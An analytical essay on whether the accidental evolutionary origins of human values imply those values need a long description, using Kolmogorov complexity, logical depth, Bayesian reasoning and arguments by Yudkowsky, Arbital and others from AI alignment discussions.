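# Do Messy Evolutionary Origins Make Human Values Complex to Describe?

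## The argument from evolution to complex values

Complexity of value is the thesis that what people care about has no short description. It comes from the literature on risks from artificial intelligence, especially the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the discussion forum LessWrong. If the thesis is true, nobody can make a powerful AI system safe by writing down its goals in a few lines. A companion thesis, fragility of value, is that a small error in specifying human values can lose most of what is valuable.

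One argument for the first thesis is that natural selection assembled human motives piecemeal over millions of years, without a plan and often by accident, so we shouldn't expect them to fit in a formula. It isn't clear that this follows. Eyes also evolved without a plan, yet they evolved many times. Judging the inference requires an exact definition of "short description", which computer science provides.

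### What counts as a short description

Here are two strings of eighteen binary digits:

`010101010101010101`

`011001011010110101`

The first string is "01" repeated nine times. The second, an example from *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), looks like a run of coin flips, and the obvious way to describe it is to list every digit. Kolmogorov complexity measures this difference. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs the object and then halts.

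The difference in program length between the two kinds of string grows as the strings get longer. If the "01" pattern runs for two million digits, only the number of repetitions in the program changes, and writing "one million" takes about twenty bits. Two million coin flips will almost certainly need a program of about two million bits, because nearly all strings of that length can't be compressed much. The digits of π also seem random, but a short program can print as many of them as we want, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) points out.

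Programs have to be in some language, and a program in Lisp will differ in length from one in Java. The difference has a ceiling, though. Someone who has the shortest Java program for a string can put a Java compiler, itself written in Lisp, in front of it, and the whole package is then a Lisp description of the string. So the Lisp figure exceeds the Java figure by at most the length of the compiler, and the same trick works in the other direction:

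|K_Lisp(x) − K_Java(x)| ≤ C

The constant C depends on the two languages and not on the string x. It hardly matters for long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones. The theorem doesn't keep C small, and one could always invent a language in which the second string above is a one-symbol command. A claim that human values take an exact number of bits would therefore mean little, but the claim that they take millions of bits rather than a few hundred is meaningful in any ordinary programming language.

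Another limit is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The length of any program that works is an upper bound, but failing to find a shorter one does not show that none exists.

The last notion is conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object when given some other data as input. Grünwald and Vitányi write it K(x|y), for the complexity of x given y. Two million coin flips are complex by themselves, but a program that receives a copy of them can be very short, because it only has to print its input. Extra input can shorten a description and, apart from a small constant, cannot lengthen it. The conditional complexity of values depends heavily on what the program is given. A program that can consult a living person may be far shorter than one that has to contain everything the person cares about.

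### The two theses and Frankena's list

The LessWrong wiki defines complexity of value as the thesis that "human values have high Kolmogorov complexity", so a few simple rules cannot sum up what people care about. It defines fragility of value as the thesis that losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable, just as dialing nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to the friend.

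The standard motivating example is a list by the moral philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, friendship, fairness in the distribution of goods and evils, achievement, self-expression, freedom, security, adventure, novelty and a good reputation. Frankena ended the list with "etc.", which the wiki's contributors regard as the tricky part because it may stand for a great many more values.

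A natural reply is that some of these values are only means to others. Perhaps people want freedom because free people are happier. *Complexity of value*, a longer entry on Arbital, an explanatory site that hosted much of Yudkowsky's later writing, gives a test for such reductions. The test is to look for a way to get the supposed end without the supposed means. An agent that cares only about happiness and has little power might well promote freedom, because freedom makes people somewhat happier. With unlimited power, its best plan would be to create a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom. Anyone who thinks that outcome is missing something values freedom for more than the happiness it brings. The test depends on readers sharing that judgment, but most probably do.

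Frankena's list has fewer than a thousand characters, but a program cannot use a word like "friendship" without a definition. In an illustration from Arbital, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, then a person in a convincing simulation. Each correction adds a requirement that the earlier ones did not imply, such as that relationships should be real, which raises the question of what a good relationship is. If later corrections never start to follow from earlier ones, the full definition is long.

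The entry divides the thesis into two claims: value consists of many independent facts (intrinsic complexity), and no elegant principle generates those facts (incompressibility). Together with fragility, these claims imply that no simple hand-written goal would capture an adequate share of the available value. The entry contrasts value with truth-finding, which has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Selection honed human brains on questions about fruit trees and poisonous snakes, and those brains could later work out general relativity. According to the complexity thesis, value has no comparable core.

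If a tiny program could pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until a species like ours turned up, human values would be simple by the strict definition, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The Arbital version of the thesis excludes such a program because it would need an absurd amount of computation and would create and discard billions of sentient races along the way. So the claim is that no *usable* short specification exists, which is weaker than the wiki's wording.

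The entry also sets aside "meta" solutions, which are instructions telling the AI to find out what people want. These are short only because people supply the missing data, and they show that the conditional complexity of values, given humans, may be low. Yudkowsky accepts this. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares write that pointing an AI at human preferences indirectly looks like a problem people could one day solve in principle, though not with current methods.

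### The godshatter argument

Someone could reach the complexity thesis without considering evolution, just by looking closely at Frankena's list. The evolutionary argument, which Yudkowsky made in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), is an attempt to explain why the list looks as it does.

Selection spreads genes according to one quantity, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of a gene reach later generations, counting copies in relatives. Yet no human before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of it, and people who have the concept still use contraception and eat candy. Yudkowsky begins the essay by asking why selection did not produce creatures that want only fitness. Such a creature is possible in principle. It would need no separate drive to eat, because it would know that starving prevents reproduction, and it would give up sweets as soon as they reduced its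 fitness.

He answers that animals had to behave adaptively for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. A brain without foresight can learn from an immediate reward, but it cannot work out that eating fat in autumn means surviving the winter and so mating in spring. Selection therefore favored genes that build brains with rewards for immediate things that tended to correlate with leaving descendants in the conditions of the time. For example, an apple tastes good, so the animal only has to work out how to get more apples. Such rewards accumulated for food, sex, nest-building, alliances, helping siblings, winning arguments and discovering truths.

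When the ancestors of humans became able to plan across many domains at once, they used this ability to pursue the rewards they already had. Yudkowsky calls this a fairly simple modification compared with removing the whole reward system and installing a single explicit goal. A human engineer might have done the latter, but selection makes small changes to what exists and cannot redesign an architecture all at once. So the single criterion of reproductive fitness has become "a thousand shards of desire", and people pursue the old rewards for their own sake, whether or not those rewards still lead to children.

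The argument is a persuasive account of why people want many things and why those things differ from reproductive success. It also rules out one short description of human values, "maximize inclusive genetic fitness". But description length does not come up in the essay, and the argument does not establish that human values need a long description. A thousand rewards might be unrelated facts, like the coin flips, or they might all follow from a rule that nobody has written down yet. Yudkowsky also allows that another billion years of evolution might produce pure fitness maximizers, which hints that the splintering into many desires belongs to a stage of evolution more than to selection itself.

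### From many values to no simple rule

The LessWrong wiki takes the further step. It summarizes the godshatter story in one sentence, in which selection pressures turn into psychological drives that then run on their own, and concludes that "we have no reason to expect" the resulting values to reduce to any one thing or to each other. This conclusion is cautious because it doesn't give a reason to expect complexity, and someone who already had other grounds for thinking values are simple could accept it without changing their mind. The wiki also allows that not all human values may matter morally, and that the ones that do might form a manageable subset.

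A commenter in a 2015–16 reading-group discussion on the forum made a bolder claim about whether simple moral theories are too neat to be right. The commenter granted that complex-looking things sometimes have surprisingly simple explanations, but argued that for something formed by "millions of years of arbitrary contingencies in a complicated environment", one can be quite confident that no really simple model will be very accurate. This argument treats evolutionary history as evidence that an accurate description of human values is long. The commenter's secondary reason was that many clever people have looked for a simple answer and not found a good one. When another participant suggested that a simple rule could take humans as its input, the commenter answered that "what humans value is valuable" is a simple model only because it does not do a model's job. That reply amounts to insisting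 on unconditional complexity, which is the length of a description that does not take humans as an input.

Yudkowsky and Soares retell the godshatter story in the supplement to their 2025 book. The leading example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* is a squirrel that hoards nuts with no idea of winter. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any brain could hold the concept, and an impulse to bury nuts could evolve far more easily than the ability to plan ahead. Similarly, genes that link the taste of sugar to an existing reward arise more easily than genes that encode "nutrition". Combined with many other pressures, this process produces, in their words, "a complicated mess of contradictory urges".

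Yudkowsky and Soares also put more weight on accident than the 2007 essay did. *Human Values Are Contingent* offers a conjecture about how kindness evolved. Early hominids needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model of someone else's. They came to feel some of what they were modeling, which is why people wince when a rock lands on another person's toe. Friendship, romantic love and family love then blurred together into general goodwill, because brains were not yet good enough to handle each by explicit reasoning. Aliens who were better at arithmetic before they began living in groups might have evolved precise instincts about degrees of kinship and no general kindness at all. Yudkowsky and Soares say the true story is probably more complicated. If the conjecture is right, it supports the claim that kindness could easily have failed to appear,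 but not any claim about how many bits it takes to describe kindness now that it exists.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* comes closer to a claim about description length. Any capable mind has to gather information whose use it cannot yet foresee. One way is to estimate the value of information and investigate when the estimate is high enough. Humans instead feel an urge to find out, enjoy finding out, approve of that enjoyment, and even feel fond of a raccoon that shows the same urge. All of this takes longer to describe than the simpler method, which would also do the job. Yudkowsky and Soares make similar points about boredom, and they describe the origins of humor as "incredibly specific and rife with contingencies".

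They apply the same reasoning to machines. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they write that the goals of an advanced AI will be "something complicated", depending on where many internal forces reach equilibrium. The book's own wording slides from calling the process complex to calling its product complex. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes one passage in which the link between what a creature is trained to do and what it ends up doing is "twisted and complex", and another in which the resulting preferences are "complicated". Hanson makes a different complaint, that the book exaggerates how little anyone can predict from a creature's past selection or training.

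### The argument in premises

Nobody in this literature sets the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction is:

1. Natural selection favors genes according to a single quantity, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The brains of early animals could neither represent that quantity nor plan toward it.
3. Selection therefore equipped them with many separate rewards, and accidents of history helped to settle which ones.
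4. General reasoning, when it evolved, served those rewards, and what people value for its own sake descends from them.
5. The product of a history like this has no short description.
6. So human values have high Kolmogorov complexity.

The first four premises are claims about biology and psychology. One can dispute them, particularly the fourth, since people sometimes reject an urge on reflection and would not call it one of their values. But only premise 5 connects the evolutionary history of human values to the length of their description, and it can be read in two ways.

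On the strong reading, a messy origin *entails* a long description, so an accidental, patched-together history never produces anything compact. One clear counterexample would refute this, and the argument's proponents nearly supply one. According to Arbital, selection for scattered practical skills gave human brains a grasp of the simple core of truth-finding. Yudkowsky and Soares say of the value-of-information calculation that "many different minds might wind up there from many different starting points", including minds that begin with a cruder drive and replace it. They deny that human values are an outcome of this sort, but they do not deny that such outcomes exist, so it would be uncharitable to attribute the strong reading to them.

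On the weak reading, a messy origin only makes a long description *likely*. This is what the reading-group commenter appears to have meant, and counterexamples one at a time cannot refute it. How much support it gives depends on a comparison. Write M for a messy origin, L for a long description and S for a short one. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(L|M) / P(S|M) = P(L) / P(S) × P(M|L) / P(M|S)

The last ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is large if things with long descriptions usually have messy origins and things with short descriptions usually do not. If both kinds have messy origins about equally often, the ratio is close to 1, and learning that human values have a messy origin should barely change one's estimate of how long their description is. Nearly all products of evolution have messy origins, whatever their description length, so for them the weak reading depends on how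 often selection produces something with a short description through a messy process.

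## Complex origins, complex content and arbitrary content

To find out how often a messy process produces something with a short description, one has to keep the process apart from the product. A thing's *complexity of origin* is the number of accidents and unforced steps in the history behind it. Its *complexity of content* is its Kolmogorov complexity, whatever the history. A third property, *arbitrariness*, is easy to confuse with both. A result is arbitrary to the degree that nothing in the problem or the reasons favored it over the alternatives. These properties can vary separately:

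| Case | Accidents in its origin | Length of description | Arbitrary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side of the road a country drives on | Possibly very many | One bit, given the two options | Yes |
| The second million digits of π | None | A short program | No |
| A random 256-bit encryption key | 256 coin flips | About 256 bits | Yes |
| The best assignment of 100 people to 100 jobs | None, given a table of their aptitudes | Up to about 525 bits without the table | No |

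A historian might need a whole book to explain why a country drives on the left, but one bit is enough to record the outcome, and driving on the right would have worked equally well. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann gives a similar example from biology in *Simplicity and Complexity* (2001). Living things use right-handed sugars and left-handed amino acids, and not their mirror images. As far as Gell-Mann knew, nobody had found a convincing physical reason for this, so it seemed to be an accident inherited from very early forms of life. This handedness affects the chemistry of every known organism, but it takes only a bit or two to describe.

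A small program can print the second million digits of π by computing π and discarding the first million digits, as the physicist Charles Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe* (1994). Chance plays no part in this, and no other digits would be correct. Almost certainly, no small program can print a given randomly generated key, even though the key's origin is simple. A computer can generate it in an instant by repeating one simple step, and nothing favors it over any other key of the same length.

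The job assignment is the least obvious case. There are 100! ways to give 100 people one job each, so singling out one of them takes about 525 bits. If the aptitude scores are unrelated numbers, every assignment is equally likely to be the best, and describing the best one usually takes nearly all of those bits. Yet none of its details are arbitrary, because (ties aside) any other assignment would lower the total score. A program that has the table can also be very short, since it only has to try every assignment and keep the best one. So even if someone established that human values take millions of bits to describe, we still wouldn't know whether they resemble the key or the job assignment.

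### How much of a history survives in its outcome

Suppose that fixed rules r turn a history h, meaning a starting state and every later accident, into an outcome x. Anyone who has the rules and the history can compute the outcome, so

K(x) ≤ K(r) + K(h) + c

where c is a small constant for the instructions that join the two parts. The inequality follows from standard facts that Ay, Müller and Szkoła use in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008). Describing the outcome alone takes no more bits than describing the outcome and the history together, and describing both takes at most K(h) + K(x|h). Given the history, a program needs only the rules to produce the outcome, so K(x|h) is at most about K(r).

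If the rules are short, only a history with many accidents can produce an outcome with a long description. The key reaches this limit, with 256 flips and 256 bits. But a history with many accidents can also produce an outcome with a short description. Many histories can lead to the same outcome, and the outcome then doesn't contain the information about which one occurred.

For example, take 1,000 coin flips and feed them to three different devices:

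- A printer writes down every flip. The result almost always costs about 1,000 bits. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself, because there aren't enough short programs to go around.
- A ball falls through 1,000 rows of pegs and goes left or right at each row according to the flip. It lands in one of 1,001 bins, and the bin depends only on how many times it went right. Ten bits are enough to name the bin.
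- A ball rolls down a funnel, and each flip gives it a small push to one side. It comes out of the spout whatever the flips were. Once the funnel is part of the description, the end point costs almost nothing.

The number of accidents is the same in each case. All 2^1000 possible histories of the ball in the funnel end in the same place, so the ball's final position contains none of the 1,000 bits needed to specify its history.

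Physical systems also differ in how much of their past they keep. In a later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett compares the sun with the solid earth. The sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but its turbulence probably erases any trace of where old sunspots were fairly quickly. The earth preserves many more details of its past. A system that settles into thermal equilibrium typically keeps no trace of its starting state or history.

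Premise 5 of the evolutionary argument is that a history like ours yields nothing with a short description. This assumes that selection acted on human motives roughly as the printer acts on the flips. The repeated evolution of eyes suggests that selection sometimes works more like the funnel.

### Measures of depth and structure

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for sequences of random coin flips, which hardly anyone would call intricate. Researchers have therefore proposed other measures of complexity, and someone who calls the products of evolution complex may mean one of these.

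Bennett's measure is *logical depth*, which is roughly the amount of computation it takes to get from a short description of an object to the object itself. Imagine a computer running a program typed at random. Let P(x) be the probability that it outputs x and halts, and let P_t(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is "t deep with b bits confidence" if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b)

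A string x is deep, relative to a running time t, if almost all of the chance that a random program outputs x comes from programs that run for longer than t. A string of zeros is shallow because a small program prints it quickly. A sequence of coin flips is shallow too, because a program that contains the sequence can print it quickly, and no program that produces it is much shorter. The second million digits of π may be deep, but Bennett notes that this is unproven.

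Bennett describes depth as the number of computational steps in an object's plausible history, which may differ from its actual history. An old rock contains isotopes that show its age, but the rock is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its long, uneventful past.

Something can also be deep when its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. In the 2012 essay, Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the earth's history with a choice made by a pseudorandom generator, a short deterministic program whose output looks random. The organisms in that world would be about as deep as ours, and presumably would look just as patched together, but they would have very little Kolmogorov complexity. The program that re-runs such a history is of no practical use, but the example shows that the products of even a very eventful past can have a short description.

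*Sophistication* separates the regular part of an object from the random part. It uses a two-part description, in which the first part specifies a set of objects and the second picks out one member. An object's sophistication is the length of the shortest first part for which the object is a typical member of the set and the whole description is close to the minimum length. For 1,000 coin flips, the set can be "all strings of 1,000 binary digits". Specifying that set takes very few bits, and picking out the string takes another 1,000. *Meaningful Information* points out that strings like this have maximal Kolmogorov complexity but a sophistication of about zero.

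Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's *effective complexity* follows the same idea but uses a probability distribution E in place of the set. In the version that Ay and colleagues made precise, one considers every distribution for which x is a typical result and for which

K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ

Here H(E) is the entropy of the distribution, roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a typical result, and Δ is a small allowance. The effective complexity of x is the lowest value of K(E) among these distributions. Gell-Mann gives the energy levels of atomic nuclei as an example of great depth with little effective complexity. Physicists once expected the laws behind these levels to be extremely complicated, but they now think two simple theories yield the levels, through calculations too elaborate for the computers of 2001.

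Gell-Mann attributes most of the effective complexity around us to "frozen accidents", chance events that produce lasting regularities. Whether this supports the evolutionary argument depends on which features one counts as regularities. In Gell-Mann's example, most people see the pattern on a necktie as regular and the soup stains as incidental, while a dry cleaner does the reverse. The laws of physics plus chance define a fairly simple probability distribution, and the biosphere is one sample from it. On that description, every accident of evolution counts as noise. To count some of them as structure, one must restrict which distributions are allowed, and Ay and colleagues discuss adding such constraints to the definition of effective complexity.

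The complexity thesis concerns the total length of a program that outputs human values. That program has to include whatever accidents are part of those values, whether we call the accidents structure or noise. Nobody will be able to prove that the total is large. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), no proof can show that a particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits, because the same limit applies to Kolmogorov complexity. The case for complex values therefore has to rest on other kinds of evidence.

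None of these measures counts accidents. *Thermodynamic depth*, which Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed, comes closest to what people mean by a messy origin. Bennett explains that it depends on an object's history and not just its present state, so a rock that formed through a great deal of dissipation would score high despite being logically shallow. Crutchfield and Shalizi, in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* (1998), call the measure "appealing but flawed" because it depends on how one divides the system into macroscopic states. A count of evolutionary accidents similarly depends on what we treat as a single event. Even if we agreed on how to count, the ball in the funnel would get the same score as the printed sequence.

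### Two senses of contingency

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case that evolution is contingent. In *Wonderful Life*, he imagines replaying the tape of life and predicts that evolution would take a "radically different" path. The philosopher John Beatty argues in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) that Gould had two ideas in mind.

One of Gould's two ideas is *unpredictability*. Identical populations in identical environments can end up different, because mutations occur at random and in different orders. The other is *causal dependence*, which means that the outcome depends on the starting point. Neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales had four-legged ancestors and still carry rudimentary pelvises. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim and "carries no trace of its past". If both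 of Gould's ideas are right, selection does not reliably produce the same result, whether populations start out the same or different.

Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with twelve cloned populations of the bacterium *E. coli* contains both kinds of contingency. Beatty's later blog essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, describes how all twelve lived in a medium containing citrate, which they could not use as food. After 30,000 generations this was still true of every population, but by 31,500 one had evolved the ability. When the researchers thawed earlier samples of that lineage and let them evolve again, the ability arose over and over. The identical populations had diverged unpredictably, and what each evolved next depended on its past. But the ability to eat citrate isn't arbitrary, because every flask contained citrate and any bacteria that could eat it would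 benefit.

Contingency also doesn't determine the length of a description. One of Gould's examples is *Pikaia*, the first known chordate, which might well have died out when many other animal forms disappeared in the late Cambrian. There might then be no vertebrates and no people, yet whether *Pikaia*'s line survived is a single yes-or-no fact. If instead a thousand independent details could each have gone either way, and all of them have persisted, describing the outcome takes about 1,000 bits. So to estimate the length, one needs to know how many alternatives there were and how independent the surviving details are of each other. Yudkowsky and Soares conjecture that kindness might never have evolved, but that conjecture doesn't include either piece of information.

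### Complex values and complex outcomes

The complexity of what people do does not establish that their values are complex, because a simple aim can produce complicated results. The goal of chess fits in one sentence, but players pursuing it have produced enough games to fill libraries. Similarly, people compose operas, breed ornamental pigeons and write tax codes, but they need not want a great many things to do so. Somebody who wanted only to be admired might still lead an extremely varied life.

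Wei Dai distinguished the complexity of values from the complexity of outcomes in a 2010 LessWrong post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. Dai agrees that human values are complex, but mainly argues that complex values need not lead to a complex future. Dai mentions only in a parenthesis that simple values need not lead to simple outcomes. In Dai's thought experiment, an alien has all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium" (matter arranged to experience pleasure), to which it gives far more weight than all the others. While that goal is out of reach, the alien behaves much like a person. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes very uniform, even though the alien's values are no simpler than ours.

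Dai suspects that something like this could be true of people. A galaxy's worth of matter and energy may easily satisfy most human desires, leaving only a few for which people would still want more resources. If so, an AI with just those few values might obtain almost everything that people want. Dai notes that this assumes values add up independently. If a value that is easy to satisfy multiplies the worth of one that isn't, the AI would need both. Dai presents this speculative idea as a possibility worth investigating. Together with the chess example, it shows that outcomes are a poor guide to the complexity of values, since a varied civilization could come from simple values and complex values could lead to a monotonous one.

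### Origins as evidence

Philosophers call judging something by where it came from the genetic fallacy ("genetic" refers to genesis, not genes). The usual examples concern beliefs. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, which is no reason to doubt the ring now that experiments have confirmed it. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious* (2002), notes that some writers have used the term more generally, for confusing a thing's origins with its nature. On the strong reading of the evolutionary argument, a messy history *entails* a long description. That claim is an example of the more general mistake, and the funnel is a counterexample to it.

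A different argument from origins is common in ethics. Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) examines attempts to use the evolutionary origins of evaluative beliefs to undermine their justification. Whether those attempts succeed has little to do with description length. For example, evolution might have given people an unjustified belief that only pleasure matters, which would have a short description.

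The weak reading, on which a messy history makes a long description *likely*, is not fallacious, because origins can be evidence. Klement explains when they are in terms of reliability. If I know that a process usually produces true beliefs, then learning that a belief came from it gives me a reason to accept that belief. Learning that a belief came from a haphazard process doesn't give me a comparable reason to reject it. A magic eight-ball answers yes-or-no questions at random, so it's right half the time, and learning that an answer came from one is not evidence that the answer is false. By analogy, a haphazard origin is evidence for a long description only to the extent that haphazard processes produce things that need long descriptions more often than things that need short ones.

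Yudkowsky takes a similar view in *The Genetic Fallacy*. He argues that a claim's source is irrelevant when there is clear-cut evidence about the claim, but reasonable to consider when there isn't. He adopts Hal Finney's suggestion to call this "the genetic heuristic". The heuristic seems to suit human values, because nobody can compute their shortest description and so we have to rely on indirect evidence, including their history.

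The upper bound on outcomes implies that, if the underlying rules are short, a thing with a long description must have had many accidents in its past. P(M|L) in the earlier Bayes calculation is therefore close to 1. Learning that a thing has a messy origin then multiplies the odds that its description is long by about 1 / P(M|S), where P(M|S) is the share of things with short descriptions that have messy origins.

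A messy origin therefore never makes a long description less likely, but how much more likely it makes one depends on the share of things with short descriptions that also have messy origins. If that share is one in ten, the odds of a long description rise tenfold. If it is nine in ten, they rise by only about 11%. For products of evolution the share is close to one, because nearly all of them have messy origins. A defender of the weak reading so needs more specific evidence that selection preserved many independent accidents when it shaped human motives.

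## What information theory proves about evolved results

The Bayes calculation also includes the prior odds, P(L)/P(S). If things with long descriptions vastly outnumber things with short ones, these odds favor a long description before anyone looks at the history. The conclusion would then be well supported even if a messy origin were very weak evidence. Arbital makes this kind of argument by counting strings, and treats it as the main reason to expect in advance that attempts to reduce value to an elegant principle will fail.

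### The counting argument

Take all the strings that are exactly 1,000 bytes long. A byte is eight bits, so there are 2^8000 of them. To save at least ten bytes on one of these strings, a program must be no longer than 990 bytes, or 7,920 bits. The number of bit strings that short, and so the largest possible number of such programs, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^7920 = 2^7921 − 1

Each program outputs at most one string. Even if none of the programs were wasted, the share of 1,000-byte strings that could lose ten bytes would be less than

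2^7921 / 2^8000 = 2^−79

which is about one in 6 × 10^23. Arbital puts the share at "fewer than 1 in 1024". That's true but far too modest, since 1,024 is 2^10, the right figure for saving more than ten *bits*. The correct number makes compressible strings look even rarer.

The count is beyond dispute, but it gives the chance that a string is compressible only if every string is equally likely, as with coin flips. For most files people store, some strings are far more likely than others. Plain English text, for example, is usually encoded in ASCII, where each character takes one byte and the first bit of that byte is always 0. A program can leave those bits out and restore them when it prints the text. Every 1,000-byte passage of English in ASCII therefore belongs to the tiny minority of compressible strings, because it shrinks by nearly 125 bytes even without using patterns in spelling or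 grammar.

A defender might answer that the 1,000 bytes are what remains of a description of human values after all such savings. That description would be incompressible, but only because the defender has assumed that it is already about as short as possible. Nobody knows whether any actual description of human values has been shortened that far. So the counting argument requires assuming either that values are like a run of coin flips or that its conclusion is already true.

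Arbital also points to past failures to reduce all value to a simple principle. Jeremy Bentham tried pleasure, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber tried improving the compression of sensory information. These failures are some evidence against such a principle, and that evidence doesn't depend on the count. But there are up to 2^801 programs of 100 bytes or fewer, and philosophers have examined a tiny fraction of them. They looked at the ones that seemed most promising, so the failures are stronger evidence than that fraction suggests. Arbital concedes that there is "no central demonstration" that every proposal must fail.

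### Simple values as a rare case

A participant in a 2011 discussion on LessWrong made a similar argument without fixing the length of the string, and called it an antiprediction. *Antiprediction*, by Nesov, Yudkowsky and colleagues, defines the term as a confident statement that sounds startling but is close to a maximum-entropy prior, which spreads probability as evenly as possible over the alternatives. Suppose we know only that some process takes between a nanosecond and a century. Saying that it is very unlikely to take one to three years may sound well informed, but that interval covers less than 3% of the range on a logarithmic scale, so the statement requires no special knowledge.

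The participant reasoned that only a few of the many possible sets of values are simple. Humans would have one of those few only if something had built them cleanly around an explicit goal, but they have "accidental complexity in every joint". Anyone who thinks human values are simple therefore needs strong evidence. Without it, the participant argued, simple values are as unlikely as finding all the air molecules in a room in one corner, arranged on a regular grid.

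Another participant asked why anyone should assume that simplicity is rare. Many of the things mathematicians study are simple, so one would first have to show that minds belong to a class whose members are usually complex.

This is a good objection, because spreading probability evenly requires choosing what to spread it over. If we spread it evenly over a logarithmic scale of time, the process in the earlier example has about a 49% chance of finishing within a second. If we treat every second in the century as equally likely, the chance is about one in three billion. We face the same choice with description lengths. If every string of 8,000 bits is equally likely, the chance of getting one with a program of 800 bits or fewer is below 2^−7199. If every description length from 1 to 8,000 bits is equally likely, the chance is one in ten. Ignorance alone gives us no reason to prefer one of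 these priors over the other.

The comparison with air also depends on collisions between molecules. At room temperature, these keep shuffling the molecules, so physicists can treat all arrangements as about equally likely. At −220 °C, the nitrogen that makes up most of the air freezes into a regular lattice. Disorderly arrangements still vastly outnumber orderly ones, but the molecules no longer move among them. To use the antiprediction for human values, one similarly has to know whether evolution, growth and learning keep shuffling motives or settle them into an orderly pattern.

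The first participant also argued that the brain holds a lot of data, and that it would be surprising if all of it came down to a simple summary. A full description of a brain is very long, but that doesn't mean a description of one thing it does must be long too. A phone holds billions of bits, yet the rule its calculator uses to add two numbers fits in a few lines. Similarly, much of the detail in a brain may have no bearing on what its owner would endorse on reflection.

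### Random programs

Suppose the coin flips go into a computer as a program instead of onto paper. In the University of Oxford's *‘Simplicity bias’ in science*, the physicist Ard Louis introduces simplicity bias with the old story of monkeys hitting typewriter keys at random. The monkeys are equally likely to type any page of a given length, but a computer that runs whatever they type as a program tends to produce outputs with short descriptions.

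For example, 1,000 coin flips recorded as zeros and ones come out all zeros with probability 2^−1000. Suppose a program that prints 1,000 zeros takes 100 bits in some programming language. A computer that runs random bits as programs in that language then prints the zeros with probability at least 2^−100, which is 2^900 times as high. A typical sequence of 1,000 flips is no more likely to come from the computer than from the coin, because its shortest program is about as long as the sequence.

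The coding theorem makes this exact. As in Bennett's definition of logical depth, let P(x) be the probability that a random program outputs x and halts. The theorem requires that no program is the beginning of another, so that the bits themselves show where a program ends. Then, for some constant c,

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x))

The left side holds because the shortest program for x is one of the programs that the coin flips can produce, and its probability is 2^(−K(x)). The right side takes more work:

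1. Run all programs in parallel, and keep a running total of the probability that each output has collected so far.
2. Whenever the total for x passes a new power of two, such as 1/8 or 1/4, reserve a code word for x of about the matching length.
3. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so there is always room for another code word.

This gives every x a name of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so anything that random programs often produce has a short description.

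The theorem undermines the antiprediction for processes of this kind, since any given simple output is far more likely than any given complex one. That doesn't mean the output will probably be simple, because complex outputs are far more numerous. Slightly fewer than 2^k outputs need k bits, and each has a probability of around 2^−k, so the two factors nearly cancel. Ignoring constants, the total probability of outputs that need k bits typically falls a little faster than 1/k. The probability is therefore spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. The ranges from 100 to 1,000 bits and from 1,000 to 10,000 bits, for example, have probabilities of the same order of magnitude, so the prior odds barely favor either side.

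Someone in the 2011 discussion objected that the usual arguments for preferring simple hypotheses apply to facts and not to values. Nothing obliges anyone to want simple things, but what humans ended up wanting is itself a fact, and how likely it was depends on the process that produced it. A better reason for caution is that evolution doesn't run random programs on a general-purpose computer. Researchers have used simulations to test whether growth from genes has a similar bias toward simple results. Evolution also has selection, which keeps some results and discards others.

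### The description length of an optimum

Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, asks why simple, regular and symmetric shapes are so common in nature. Many of these shapes solve an optimization problem. For example, a sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume, so it loses the least heat. Dingle proves a limit on the description length of anything that does well on such a problem.

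Let X be a finite set of candidates of size n, such as all binary strings with n digits, and let f be a computable function that gives each candidate a score. Rank the candidates by score, with r = 1 for the best, and call the one in position r x_r. Then

K(x_r|n) ≤ K(X|n) + K(f) + K(r|n) + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the candidate. The proof is a program that works by brute force:

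1. List every member of X in a fixed order.
2. Calculate the score of each one with f.
3. Sort the list from the highest score to the lowest, leaving ties in their original order.
4. Print the candidate in position r.

Given n, this program needs instructions for generating X and for calculating f, and the number r. The rest is the same for every problem. The shortest program that outputs x_r can't be longer than this one, which proves the inequality.

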